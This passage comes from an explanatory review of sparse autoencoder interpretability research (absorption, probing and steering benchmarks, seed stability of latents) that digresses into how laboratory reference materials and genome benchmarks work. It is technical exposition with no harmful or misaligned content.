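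Absorption makes latents less reliable as detectors. A latent that seems to track deceptive text, for example, may miss the cases for which the dictionary has a more specific latent. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing the L0 mostly exchanged one kind of error for another, because the best-matching latents in sparser dictionaries gave fewer false alarms but missed more words. Anyone can easily check the claim about latent 6510 by loading the dictionary and running the word "short" through it.

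### Do reasoning latents respond to reasoning?

Absorption stops a latent from firing in places where its label applies, while other latents fire on something much simpler than their label suggests. Several research groups have looked for reasoning latents by comparing activations on worked solutions with activations on other text. But worked solutions contain many phrases like "wait" and "let us consider", so a latent that fires on such phrases would pass this test without tracking reasoning.

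Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, applied the same selection method to Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries from three layers each of the 4B and 12B chat models, and to a dictionary for a DeepSeek reasoning model from an earlier paper on reasoning latents. From each dictionary they took the 100 latents that differed most between reasoning and non-reasoning text, then inserted a few of each latent's strongest trigger tokens into non-reasoning text. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of the latents responded, counting small effects, and 23% to 66% showed large effects.

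The team then had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, examine 248 of the latents that had not responded. Gemini wrote non-reasoning texts that activated each latent and paraphrases of reasoning texts that failed to activate it. None of the 248 met the team's definition of a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal academic phrases such as "We are given".

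However, the definition of a reasoning latent is strict. The latent must not respond to surface cues and must keep firing when the reasoning is reworded, and Ma and colleagues gave Gemini up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. They also cut all texts into 64-token passages, which leaves little room for a long argument. They acknowledge that reasoning might be spread over many latents, or that some latents might mix surface cues with aspects of reasoning. They chose their own candidates and did not retest the numbered latents from earlier papers. Their results are therefore a strong reason to distrust the selection method, but they do not refute the label of any particular published latent.

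### How latents compare with simpler tools

An imperfect latent may still be useful, since every other method has errors too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes that read Gemma Scope latents with ordinary probes that read Gemma 2 9B's activations directly. Co-authors Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda had also worked on Gemma Scope and on the study of known and unknown names.

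The comparison covered 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. For each task, the SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents in layer 20 that differed most between positive and negative examples. The team then imagined a researcher who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. If the best ordinary probe has a validation AUC of 0.90 and an SAE probe has 0.91, the researcher picks the SAE probe and uses its score on separate test data as the result. This method measures how much SAEs add to existing tools without counting lucky test results in their favor.

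With plenty of balanced data, the imagined researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance fell slightly. SAEs brought no average improvement with as few as two training examples, although the team had expected them to help more when data was scarce. They also brought none when one class was much rarer than the other, and SAE probes did no better than ordinary ones when the training labels contained errors. Kantamneni and colleagues replicated their core results on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope.

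They could also trace some failures to individual latents. Latent 122774, in a dictionary with a width of 131K and an L0 of 114, detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on French translations, because it does not fire on the French phrase. The latent seems to track an English expression rather than the concept of a living room.

An earlier study by Bricken and others found that SAE probes did slightly better than ordinary probes when they used each latent's highest value anywhere in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks, SAE probes beat ordinary probes that read only the last token 19.6% of the time. The figure fell to 8.7% after they added an ordinary probe that could also draw on the whole text. This suggests that the earlier advantage may have come partly from a weak baseline. But Kantamneni and colleagues could not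 establish why the results differed, because they had no access to the single dataset used in the earlier study.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to steering. The team took 500 concepts from the Neuronpedia labels of Gemma Scope latents for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept, which the team used to test how well different methods detect it. They also steered the chat models to test how well each method could bring the concept into a response.

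Another language model rated each steered response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the overall score 0. For example, a response that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every line but ignores the instruction scores 0.

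The table gives average scores for some of the methods. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small number of extra weights, and difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
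| Latent with the matching Neuronpedia label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen using the example texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The last two rows suggest that much of the gap in detection comes from the labels. The same dictionaries often contained a much better latent for the concept, which the team could find with 144 labelled examples. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels account for at least part of the SAEs' weak results. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected Italian places with an AUC of 0.989 but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". For steering, however, choosing the latent that best detected a concept did not improve results.

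Some comparisons are less controlled. On CLaS-Bench, a 2026 benchmark for controlling which language a model writes in, difference in means scores 84.5 with ordinary activations and 42.3 in a version that uses SAE latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the two scores come from different layers of Llama 3.1 8B, so the SAE may not cause the whole gap.

### Replies to the negative results

One reply is that researchers steered with the wrong latents. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each latent an output score, which measures whether changing the latent makes the model favour the words its direction points to. On Gemma 2 2B and 9B, dropping latents with low scores raised average steering success, including in later layers. They compared this with dropping the same number of latents at random, so the gain did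 not come simply from having fewer.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels as well. They ran posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, through Gemma 2 9B and matched each Gemma Scope latent to the user tags on the posts where it fired. For example, a latent that fired mainly on posts tagged "baseball" got that label. After removing rare tags and latents with low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches. On several sites, steering with these latents scored about as well as the LoRA result from AxBench, but below prompting.

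Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random latents under their original Neuronpedia labels, and the results largely agreed with AxBench, so the low scores seem to be reproducible. The improvement from better selection also seems reproducible, since most of it remained when they left out the output score and used only the tags. They tuned the steering strength for each latent and describe AxBench as using one strength for all latents. But Wu and colleagues write that they chose the strength separately for every concept, so this difference may matter less than Jørgensen and Hansen suggest.

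In AxBench, Wu and colleagues started with a sample of published labels and tested how well the matching latents steer. Jørgensen and Hansen instead searched for the latents that best matched any of their tags, and dropped concepts for which the dictionary had no good match. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may not find it among the 50 best. If they have labelled examples of that concept, they could also fine-tune the model or calculate a difference in means.

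Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept that SAEs may be worse for acting on known concepts, but argue that they are powerful tools for discovering unknown ones. Probing and steering both start with a concept the researcher has chosen. To train a probe for grammatical errors, for example, someone must think of looking for them and have examples. A dictionary's latents are learned before anyone chooses a concept, so they can reveal concepts that nobody was looking for.

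Two findings in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues give this argument some support. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, they noticed a latent whose activations often conflicted with the labels. Many of the disputed sentences really were ungrammatical, and when three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, the result differed from the label for 25% of them. In another dataset, the latent that best separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing fired mainly on punctuation. The team then checked the last character of each text and found that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop.

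In both cases, an ordinary probe could have revealed the same problem, but the team noticed it first through latents, partly because Neuronpedia already had the tools for examining them. The incidents are evidence that a public dictionary can help researchers find a useful question, but weaker evidence that they needed one to do so. They also don't show how often browsing latents turns up nothing useful.

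### Which uses depend on latents being true features?

Repeating a result exactly does not show that a latent captures a real concept. To repeat a result, Che and Li needed the dictionary file, the latent's number, the language model, the prompts and the steering strength. With the same settings, latent 11898 will have the same effect on Gemma 2 2B whether it captures a real concept, a mixture of several or an accident of training. A random direction would also give repeatable results if everyone had the same copy.

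Methods can be compared fairly even if the latents are not true features. AxBench needs a fixed dictionary so that a later group can change how latents are selected without also changing the SAE, as Jørgensen and Hansen did for other layers of the same suite. The scores measure how useful the latents are for a task, which can differ from how accurately they describe the model. Kantamneni and colleagues note that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give probes only a mild advantage. Latents with poor scores may therefore still be true features, and the model may not normally use the latents that steer it well.

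The evidence needed to settle a dispute about a latent depends on whether the claim is about the SAE or the model. "Latent 6510 fires on every word that starts with S" is a claim about the SAE, and it is refuted because the latent doesn't fire on "short", even if Gemma has no such feature. "Gemma declines questions because latent 11898 is active" is a claim about the model, and it can be true only if the latent matches something the model uses. Neither examples of text that activate the latent nor strong steering can establish this. In their guide to weighing evidence, Lamsiyah and colleagues ask for realistic changes to the input, checks that reconstruction error did not cause the effect, and tests of other routes through the model. Any group can run these tests using the public weights, but the released dictionary does not include the results.

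## How do reference materials work in laboratory science?

A laboratory that measures cholesterol in blood cannot tell from its own results whether its instrument reads too high. Repeating a measurement shows how much the results scatter, but a faulty instrument can give the same wrong answer every time. Laboratories usually check for this by measuring a sample whose cholesterol content somebody else has established. Written rules in metrology, the science of measurement, cover how to make and use such samples, and they give "reference" a much stricter meaning than it has for sparse autoencoder suites.

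### What counts as a reference material

The field's standard dictionary is the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM), which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains. JCGM's *[VIM3] 5.13 reference material* defines a reference material as one that is uniform and stable enough in specified properties and has been established as suitable for its intended use. Examples include water of stated purity for calibrating viscometers, fish tissue with a stated amount of a dioxin, and a colour chart.

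A reference material doesn't need an assigned value. Human serum with no assigned cholesterol concentration, for example, can serve as one. A laboratory can measure the serum every morning to see whether its results are drifting or scattering more than usual, but it needs a material with an assigned value to check whether those results are correct.

A certified reference material also needs documents from an authoritative body. According to JCGM's *[VIM3] 5.14 certified reference material*, these must give at least one property value with its uncertainty and traceability, obtained by valid procedures. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sells many such materials. It calls a value "certified" only when it has the highest confidence in it, having investigated or accounted for every known or suspected source of bias. Under NIST's *SRM Definitions*, the same material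 can also have non-certified values, which are best estimates that fall short of this standard. For example, a serum might have a certified value for cholesterol but only an estimate for a vitamin.

### Where an assigned value comes from

Suppose a producer grinds a batch of fish tissue and fills 500 jars. The average dioxin content is 50 units, but some jars contain 48 and others 52. Two laboratories with different jars could then disagree even if both measured perfectly. To check homogeneity, the producer measures several jars more than once and separates the variation between jars from the scatter of the measurements. The final draft of ISO 33405 (International Organization for Standardization, 2024) describes several designs for such studies. It also covers variation within a jar, which determines the smallest portion a laboratory can use, because a very small sample may not represent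 the whole jar.

The material must also keep its properties in transport and storage. Producers can store jars at several temperatures and compare them later, or use harsher conditions to speed up any change. They may also need to keep testing the material while they are selling it. *Metrological Tools for the Reference Materials and Reference Instruments* (Beauchamp, Camara and colleagues, 2020), a guide to NIST's materials, includes stability data for elements in oyster tissue and for β-carotene in frozen human serum. One property of a material can stay stable while another changes, since a metal cannot break down the way an organic molecule can.

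Uncertainty from all these sources becomes part of the uncertainty of the assigned value. A common formula is

u_CRM = √(u_char² + u_hom² + u_stab²),

where u_char is the uncertainty from measuring the batch, u_hom comes from differences between jars and u_stab from possible changes over time. If these are 0.4, 0.3 and a negligible amount, the uncertainty of the assigned value is √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5. Measuring the batch more precisely would reduce the first term but would not make the jars any more alike.

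Traceability connects a reference material's value to something outside the producer's laboratory through a documented chain of calibrations, each with its own uncertainty. For the cholesterol in a serum, the chain can end at the International System of Units (SI). Other chains can end at an agreed scale, such as octane number or pH. The VIM gives the example of vaccines with values in International Units assigned by the World Health Organization. Traceability to an agreed scale also makes results comparable between laboratories.

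ISO's *General requirements for the competence of reference material producers* (2016), usually called ISO 17034, requires the producer to be a legal entity, or a defined part of one, that can be held responsible for the work. The producer must identify threats to its impartiality, such as commercial pressure, and show how it deals with them. It may pay another laboratory to process or test the material, but it must assign the values and their uncertainties itself. The standard also covers how the producer handles complaints and faulty work. ISO reviewed the standard in 2022 and kept it in force.

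### Checking a laboratory for bias

Suppose a certificate gives a value of 50.0 with a standard uncertainty of 0.5. A laboratory measures the material and gets 51.8, with a standard uncertainty of 0.6. The values differ by 1.8, but some difference is expected because neither is exact. The University of Tartu's course *Estimation of measurement uncertainty in chemical analysis* explains that the reference value is uncertain too, so a laboratory can only estimate its bias. It also lists other ways to estimate bias, including comparison with a more accurate procedure.

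The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) publishes a simple test for users of certified materials. JRC (2025) first combines the two uncertainties:

u_Δ = √(u_lab² + u_CRM²) = √(0.6² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.78.

Doubling this gives an expanded uncertainty of about 1.56, at a confidence level of roughly 95%. The laboratory's difference of 1.8 is larger, so the difference is significant and the laboratory has a detectable bias.

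Certificates often give the expanded uncertainty instead of the standard uncertainty. A certificate for this material might list 50.0 ± 1.0, with a note that the 1.0 already includes the factor of two. A laboratory that overlooked the note and used 1.0 in the formula would get a limit of about 2.33 and wrongly pass.

Less precise laboratories can pass more easily. If the laboratory's standard uncertainty were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the limit would rise to about 2.06, and the same result of 51.8 would pass. Passing therefore means only that the check found no bias, and a laboratory with very uncertain results could still have a large bias. A laboratory with no bias would also fail about one check in twenty by chance.

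The check also needs a material that the laboratory has not used to calibrate the same measurement. If technicians adjust an instrument until the material reads 50.0, a second reading of 50.0 does not show that the instrument is right. The VIM therefore says that a laboratory can use a material for calibration or quality assurance in a given measurement, but not both.

### What the written procedure still has to fix

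To get its result of 51.8, the laboratory had to choose how much powder to weigh out, how to dissolve it, how to set the instrument and how many readings to average. The reference material does not determine these choices. Its certificate includes instructions for use and storage, but their purpose is to keep the stated value valid. The laboratory's own operating procedure must cover how to treat the fish that customers send in, and the laboratory uses the material to check whether that procedure, as the staff carried it out, gives the right answer.

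Acceptance limits also come from outside the reference material. The factor of two in the bias check comes from JRC's guidance, and a laboratory could have good reasons to use another. A bias of 1.8 may not matter for a rough survey, but could be serious if the legal limit for a food were 51. ISO's *Reference materials* (2024), the guide to using these materials, is meant partly to help people who draft and review standard operating procedures write ones that use reference materials well.

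Some properties are defined by the procedure used to measure them. ISO 17034 calls these properties operationally defined and gives extractable lead in soil, crude fibre in food and impact toughness as examples. Suppose a weak acid extracts 40 milligrams of lead from a kilogram of soil, while a stronger acid extracts 60. Neither result is wrong, because "extractable" means whatever the chosen acid extracts under the chosen conditions. A laboratory that used the stronger acid could not check its accuracy against a value assigned using the weaker one. The procedure therefore has to be written before a reference material for such a property can be produced.

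### When a material does not behave like a real sample

Reference materials often differ from the samples that laboratories normally test, because producers may dry, grind or freeze them, or add extra amounts of a substance. Such a material is commutable if it still behaves like real samples under different measurement procedures. For medical tests, Miller (2019) explains in *Understanding and Implementing Commutability* that a given amount of a substance should produce the same response in the reference material as in a patient's sample. IUPAC's *commutability of a reference material* defines the property by comparing how two procedures' results relate for the material with how they relate for other specified samples, usually routine ones.

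Suppose procedures A and B agree on every patient's sample, but for a reference material with a value of 100, A gives 100 and B gives 110. The maker of B sees an apparent bias of 10% and divides all of B's results by 1.1. Procedure B now gives the right value for the material, but it gives 91 for a patient whose true value is 100, so it no longer agrees with A on patients' samples.

Doctors assess vitamin D status by measuring a molecule called 25-hydroxyvitamin D. NIST's first serum reference material for vitamin D tests, SRM 972, had four serum pools. One contained added 3-epimer, which has the same atoms as the main form of 25-hydroxyvitamin D in a slightly different arrangement, in roughly the same amount as the main form. The two forms have the same mass, so measurements by mass spectrometry can mix them up unless the laboratory separates them first. Phinney, Bedner and colleagues described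 the material in 2012 and found this separation essential for accurate results.

A method that counted both molecules would therefore give about twice the correct value for this pool. Most adults have little of the epimer in their blood, so the same method might be only slightly wrong for them. If a laboratory using it halved all its results to match the certificate, a patient with a true level of 30 nanograms per millilitre would appear to have about 15. The pool was still a good test of whether a method could separate the two molecules, but it was unsuitable for calibrating methods that couldn't.

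The problem also occurs outside medicine. According to Spectroscopy Europe, certified soil materials are not generally commutable for direct techniques such as X-ray fluorescence. These techniques examine the solid sample itself, so differences in grain size or moisture between a finely ground material and field soil can affect the result.

A material can be commutable for some procedures but not others. Camara, Cas and colleagues (2018), in *Recommendations for assessing commutability part 3*, consider a material fit for purpose only for the measuring systems for which its commutability has been demonstrated. They also recommend checking a procedure's calibration model before concluding that the material is at fault. ISO 15194, a standard for medical materials, requires a commutability assessment, while BSI's *reference materials approaches for characterization and assessment of homogeneity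 and stability* describes ISO 33405 as offering only brief guidance on when one is needed.

### Materials whose property is an identity

Some reference materials have a stated identity or class instead of a quantity. A jar may contain leaves of the silver maple, *Acer saccharinum*, or the chemical PCB 105. ISO's *Approaches for the production of reference materials with qualitative properties* (2024), or ISO 33406, calls these nominal properties. Two nominal values can only be meaningfully compared by whether they are the same. If the label on the maple leaves read *Acer saccharum*, the sugar maple, it would be wrong, however similar the two names look. Ordinal properties have an order but no meaningful distances between values. Fluorite is 4 on the Mohs scale of mineral hardness and gypsum is 2, but fluorite is not twice as hard.

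Uncertainty and traceability do not carry over easily to properties such as identity. An identity like "PCB 105" has no numerical value, so a producer cannot attach a ± range to it. The main international guide to measurement uncertainty has no method for this case, and the VIM defines traceability through calibrations, which an identity does not have. ISO 33406 instead describes how producers can express their confidence in an identity and how a documented chain of comparisons can link it to a reference.

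The final draft (ISO, 2023) allows a producer to rely on provenance, such as records that trace a plant from a known specimen to the final package, but recommends additional evidence of identity. A producer can also compare measurements with criteria chosen in advance. For a polymer, these might require every peak in its infrared spectrum to lie within 3 cm⁻¹ of the matching peak in a reference spectrum, with no missing or extra peaks. Because published criteria can change, the producer should state the ones it used or give their date.

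Different substances can pass the same test, so several kinds of evidence are stronger than one. Suppose the odds that a sample is beef are 9 to 1 based on its records, and a test is positive for 99% of beef samples and 1% of others. A positive result multiplies the odds by 99, to 891 to 1, or a probability of about 99.9%. This assumes that whatever might make the records wrong does not also affect the test. The draft acknowledges that deciding when there is enough evidence remains somewhat subjective, and suggests peer review.

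ISO 33406 offers guidance on these points. In *International Standard ISO 33406*, Davis, Possolo and colleagues (2024) expect that requirements may follow as the field advances.

### Genome in a Bottle

DNA is a demanding case because its identity can mean either the species it came from or its whole sequence. Genome in a Bottle, a consortium led by NIST, provides human DNA for checking the whole sequence. Sequencing machines read DNA in fragments. Software matches each fragment to the human reference genome, a published sequence with numbered positions, and lists the places where the person's DNA differs from it. These differences are called variants.

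NIST sells DNA from the consortium's first genome as RM 8398. Under NIST's naming rules, a number in the 8000s marks a reference material without NIST-certified values. The DNA comes from a large batch of cultured cells, which helps keep the vials alike. Cells can acquire mutations as they grow, so DNA from a later batch of the same cell line may differ slightly.

Existing methods disagreed, so none could provide the correct list of variants alone. In 2014, Zook, Chapman and colleagues therefore combined 14 data sets from five sequencing technologies, using seven programs to match fragments and three to identify variants. Where the data sets disagreed, the team favored data without signs of systematic error, such as fragments that could have come from several places in the genome. They left out regions where they could not reach a confident answer and recorded why.

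The benchmark consists of a list of variants and a map of the regions where the list is meant to be reliable. To use it, a laboratory sequences the DNA with its normal procedure and compares its own list with the benchmark's inside those regions. If the benchmark lists 1,000 variants there and the laboratory reports 980 of them and 10 others, it has found 98% of the true variants, and about 99% of its reported variants are correct. Outside the mapped regions, the benchmark cannot show whether a reported variant is real.

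The omitted regions are mostly the hard ones, such as long stretches that occur in several near-identical copies. In 2022, Wagner, Olson and colleagues used technologies that read longer pieces of DNA to extend the benchmark for another of the consortium's genomes from 85% to 92% of the reference sequence for the non-sex chromosomes. When they checked the same set of variants from short fragments against both versions, they found eight times as many missed variants with the new one. The earlier benchmark had excluded many of the places where the laboratory method failed, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the benchmark's version.

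### The reference genome as a coordinate system

Unlike the DNA in the vial, the human reference genome gives every position an address, so that clinics in Lagos and Oslo can report the same variant in the same way. The address must include the version of the reference, because the same piece of DNA can have different position numbers in the two widely used versions, GRCh37 and GRCh38. The reference combines DNA from several people, so it is not the correct sequence for any patient, and a difference from it is not an error.

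The reference only provides addresses, but it can affect what laboratories find. Software matches fragments to the reference by similarity, so a fragment with a variant fits slightly less well than one without. Suppose a person has inherited a variant from only one parent, and a laboratory reads 50 fragments with it and 50 without. If the software discards five of the fragments with the variant and none of the others, the variant's share falls from 50% to about 47%. In regions of the genome where people differ greatly from the reference, the software may discard so many fragments that it misses the variant.

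Errors in the reference can do more damage. In a second 2022 study, Wagner and colleagues found that one version of the reference contained false extra copies of some medically important genes, including *CBS* and *KCNE1*. Fragments from the real gene matched both copies equally well, so the software could not place them with confidence and missed variants. Masking the false copies raised the share of variants found from 8% to 100% in one comparison. Laboratories that used the same faulty reference could have agreed with one another while missing the same variants.

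A more varied reference can reduce the bias. In 2023, Liao, Asri and colleagues published a draft "pangenome" that combines the genomes of 47 people. Using it to analyse short DNA fragments produced 34% fewer errors in finding small variants than methods based on GRCh38. They could measure that improvement only because they had separate evidence of which variants were present.

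## Would another training run give the same features?

Each dictionary in Gemma Scope comes from one training run, and a second run with the same settings but a different seed could have produced different features. For a physical reference material, the uncertainty of the assigned value includes differences between jars. Published latents come with no comparable estimate, so researchers have to train more dictionaries to find out how much a latent depends on the seed.

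### How to compare two dictionaries

Latents have no natural order. Shuffling a dictionary's latents, while keeping each one's encoder and decoder weights together, doesn't change the reconstructions, so latent 500 in one run need not correspond to latent 500 in another. Researchers look for its counterpart by comparing directions, usually with cosine similarity. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, which has 2,304 dimensions, have an average absolute cosine similarity of only about 0.02.

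The simplest method pairs each latent with the most similar one in the other dictionary, but several latents can share the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. Suppose latent A1 has a similarity of 0.9 to B1 and 0.8 to B2, while A2 has 0.8 to B1 and 0.1 to B2. The simplest method pairs both A1 and A2 with B1. In a one-to-one pairing, matching A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, for an average of 0.5. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for an average of 0.8.

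Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, run this algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They count a latent as shared only if both runs give it the same counterpart and both similarities are at least 0.7. The similarities they measured fell mostly into a high group and a low group, so there is some justification for a threshold between the two. However, 0.7 is still fairly lenient, because directions with that similarity are about 45 degrees apart, and a scaled copy of one can account for only 49% (0.7²) of the other's squared length.

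### Runs that differ only in their seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK dictionaries on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M, one of EleutherAI's small language models. Both runs used 32,768 latents and the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents.

They then trained seven more dictionaries, for nine in total. On average, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each new run, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would go unmatched in all eight. Some latents evidently reappear in most runs, while others hardly ever do.

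Two dictionaries for an MLP in Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents each, shared only 30% of their latents. In tests on smaller models, wider dictionaries and TopK dictionaries with a larger k shared a smaller fraction, while longer training raised the fraction. ReLU dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK dictionaries, even at similar sparsity. This helps explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller ReLU dictionaries, found more than 90% of latents in common.

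Latents without a match can still be meaningful. One latent in the Pythia experiment responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given that description, a language model predicted where the latent fired, scoring 0.865 out of 1. The latent and its assigned partner in the second run had a similarity of just 0.10, and the partner had a vague description about characters inside longer words. Shared latents had better descriptions on average, but anyone who had trained only the second dictionary would probably have missed the court citation latent.

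Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss having many local optima, solutions that no small change to the weights can improve. Training from a different starting point can lead to a different optimum. They had expected these solutions to share more latents than they did.

### The single seed behind Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose in a personal communication that every dictionary in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Users of the suite therefore cannot measure how much its latents depend on the seed.

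Using the same seed for every layer also complicates comparisons between layers. Dictionaries of the same shape can then start with identical weights, so latent 500 might start with the same direction in layers 12 and 13. Activations in neighbouring layers are similar too, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Training can therefore move the two latents in much the same way, towards the same solution among many. With independent seeds, the latents could be less similar even though the activations were just as similar.

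Latents in different layers may match closely because the model carries a concept forward, or because their dictionaries were initialized with the same random seed. Balagansky and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm to match Gemma Scope latents in adjacent layers, and Paulo and Belrose think that study's positive results probably depend on the shared seed. Matched latents that often have the same index in both dictionaries would be a sign of this, since that would almost never happen with independent initializations.

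*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) suggests how much a shared starting point can matter. It examines archetypal SAEs, which tie their latents to typical activations in the data and had seemed unusually stable from run to run. These SAEs start training with their latents at the centres of clusters of activations. Giving an ordinary TopK SAE for Pythia 160M the same starting points reduced its score for disagreement between runs from 0.200 to 0.112, below the full archetypal SAE's 0.170. Latents that start at cluster centres have less far to move during training than latents that start at random, so a shared random start may have a weaker effect in Gemma Scope.

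### What the extra seeds in Gemma Scope 2 can measure

Gemma Scope 2 allows a direct test for some of its dictionaries. The table of releases by McDougall and colleagues lists extra training seeds for the SAEs and transcoders at four layers of each model, but for only one combination of width and L0. The same is true of the crosscoders that span those four layers, and of the cross-layer transcoders for the 270M and 1B models. The sets that cover every layer at two widths have no extra seeds.

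| Gemma 3 model | Layers with extra seeds (counting from 0) |
|---|---|
| 270M | 5, 9, 12, 15 |
| 1B | 7, 13, 17, 22 |
| 4B | 9, 17, 22, 29 |
| 12B | 12, 24, 31, 41 |
| 27B | 16, 31, 40, 53 |

Users can calculate from these dictionaries what share of latents reappears under another seed, and whether that share differs by layer or model size. They can also check individual findings. If a latent in layer 17 of the 4B model seems to make the model decline questions, a researcher can look for its counterpart in the dictionary trained with the other seed and repeat the experiment. Comparing layer 9 under one seed with layer 17 under another would avoid the problem of a common starting point, but the four layers are too far apart to allow comparisons between adjacent layers.

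A few extra runs give only a rough estimate of how often any single latent reappears. A latent that appears in half of all runs has a one in four chance of appearing in both of two extra runs, and would then look perfectly stable. The results also apply only to dictionaries with the same width and L0, since both affect how much dictionaries have in common.

The chat dictionaries can't substitute for extra seeds because they started from the finished base dictionaries, so the two may resemble each other more than independently trained dictionaries would. Starting this way does make it easier to see what chat training changed in the model. The crosscoders likewise started from single-layer SAEs, and at least one crosscoder's directions were still fairly close to their starting values after training. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that the single-layer latents were good approximations,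 but it could also mean that training tends to settle near wherever it starts.

### Stable latents and reproducible subspaces

With enough runs, researchers can estimate how reliably each latent reappears. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the residual stream in layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, and again only the starting weights differed. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent whose decoder direction had a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of them.

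This is much higher than the 42% for Pythia, but the experiments differ. Gerasimov and colleagues studied the residual stream of a different model rather than an MLP, and their dictionaries were half as wide. They also compared only decoder directions, whereas Paulo and Belrose required the encoder to agree as well. Allowing several latents to share a partner made little difference, since the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs latents one to one, gave almost the same matches.

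Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. They compared how many stable and unstable latents different activation rules produced, again in layer 7 of GPT-2. Explained variance is 1 minus the FVU.

| Activation rule | L0 | Stable | Unstable | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 0.833 |
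| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 0.892 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 0.884 |

The JumpReLU row is the most relevant to Gemma Scope, which uses that rule. The team also trained TopK dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B. In layer 12, 56.3% of latents were stable and 1.3% unstable at a width of 16,384, compared with 48.2% and 2.4% at 65,536. These figures suggest that few latents in a dictionary like Gemma Scope's would be there only because of the random seed, but that a large share would be missing from at least some runs.

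Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much each group matters by removing latents from the reconstruction. Stable latents fire on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make the comparison fairer. Removing the unstable latents still had little effect on explained variance or GPT-2's predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage.

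The descriptions of the two groups differ as well. Typical unstable latents respond to a few letters, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while one stable latent responds to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable latents. Given only the descriptions of 100 latents, half of them stable, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 as stable or unstable.

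Individual unstable latents rarely reappear in other runs, but as a group they cover much the same part of activation space in every run. The team found the main directions among one run's unstable latents, and these directions accurately accounted for the unstable latents of other runs. This would happen if each run described the same subspace (a flat region, such as a plane, within a larger space) using different axes.

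Matching can miss such a common subspace. Suppose one dictionary has the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. Both sets consist of three perpendicular vectors of length 1, so both span three-dimensional space. Either dictionary can reproduce the activation (1, 1, 1) exactly by giving each of its latents an activation of 1. But the highest similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 2/3, or about 0.67, so matching at a threshold of 0.7 finds no latents in common.

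Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 features whose directions they had chosen. Eighty were spread across a 32-dimensional space, while the other 20 all lay in one plane. Dictionaries trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the dictionaries approximately recovered the plane.

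In GPT-2, by Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, unstable latents occupy a region with 59% to 65% as many dimensions as the full space, or roughly 450 to 500 out of 768. Because the region is so large, knowing that two runs cover it reveals little about any single latent in it. The team also acknowledges that other mechanisms may produce some of the unstable latents.

### Dictionaries of different widths

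Even with a fixed seed, researchers still have to choose a width, and this choice also affects which latents they get. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any width gives a canonical set of units. By this they mean a set that is unique, complete and atomic, so that none of its units can be broken down further. (The "canonical" dictionaries in SAELens are only a conventional choice of L0.)

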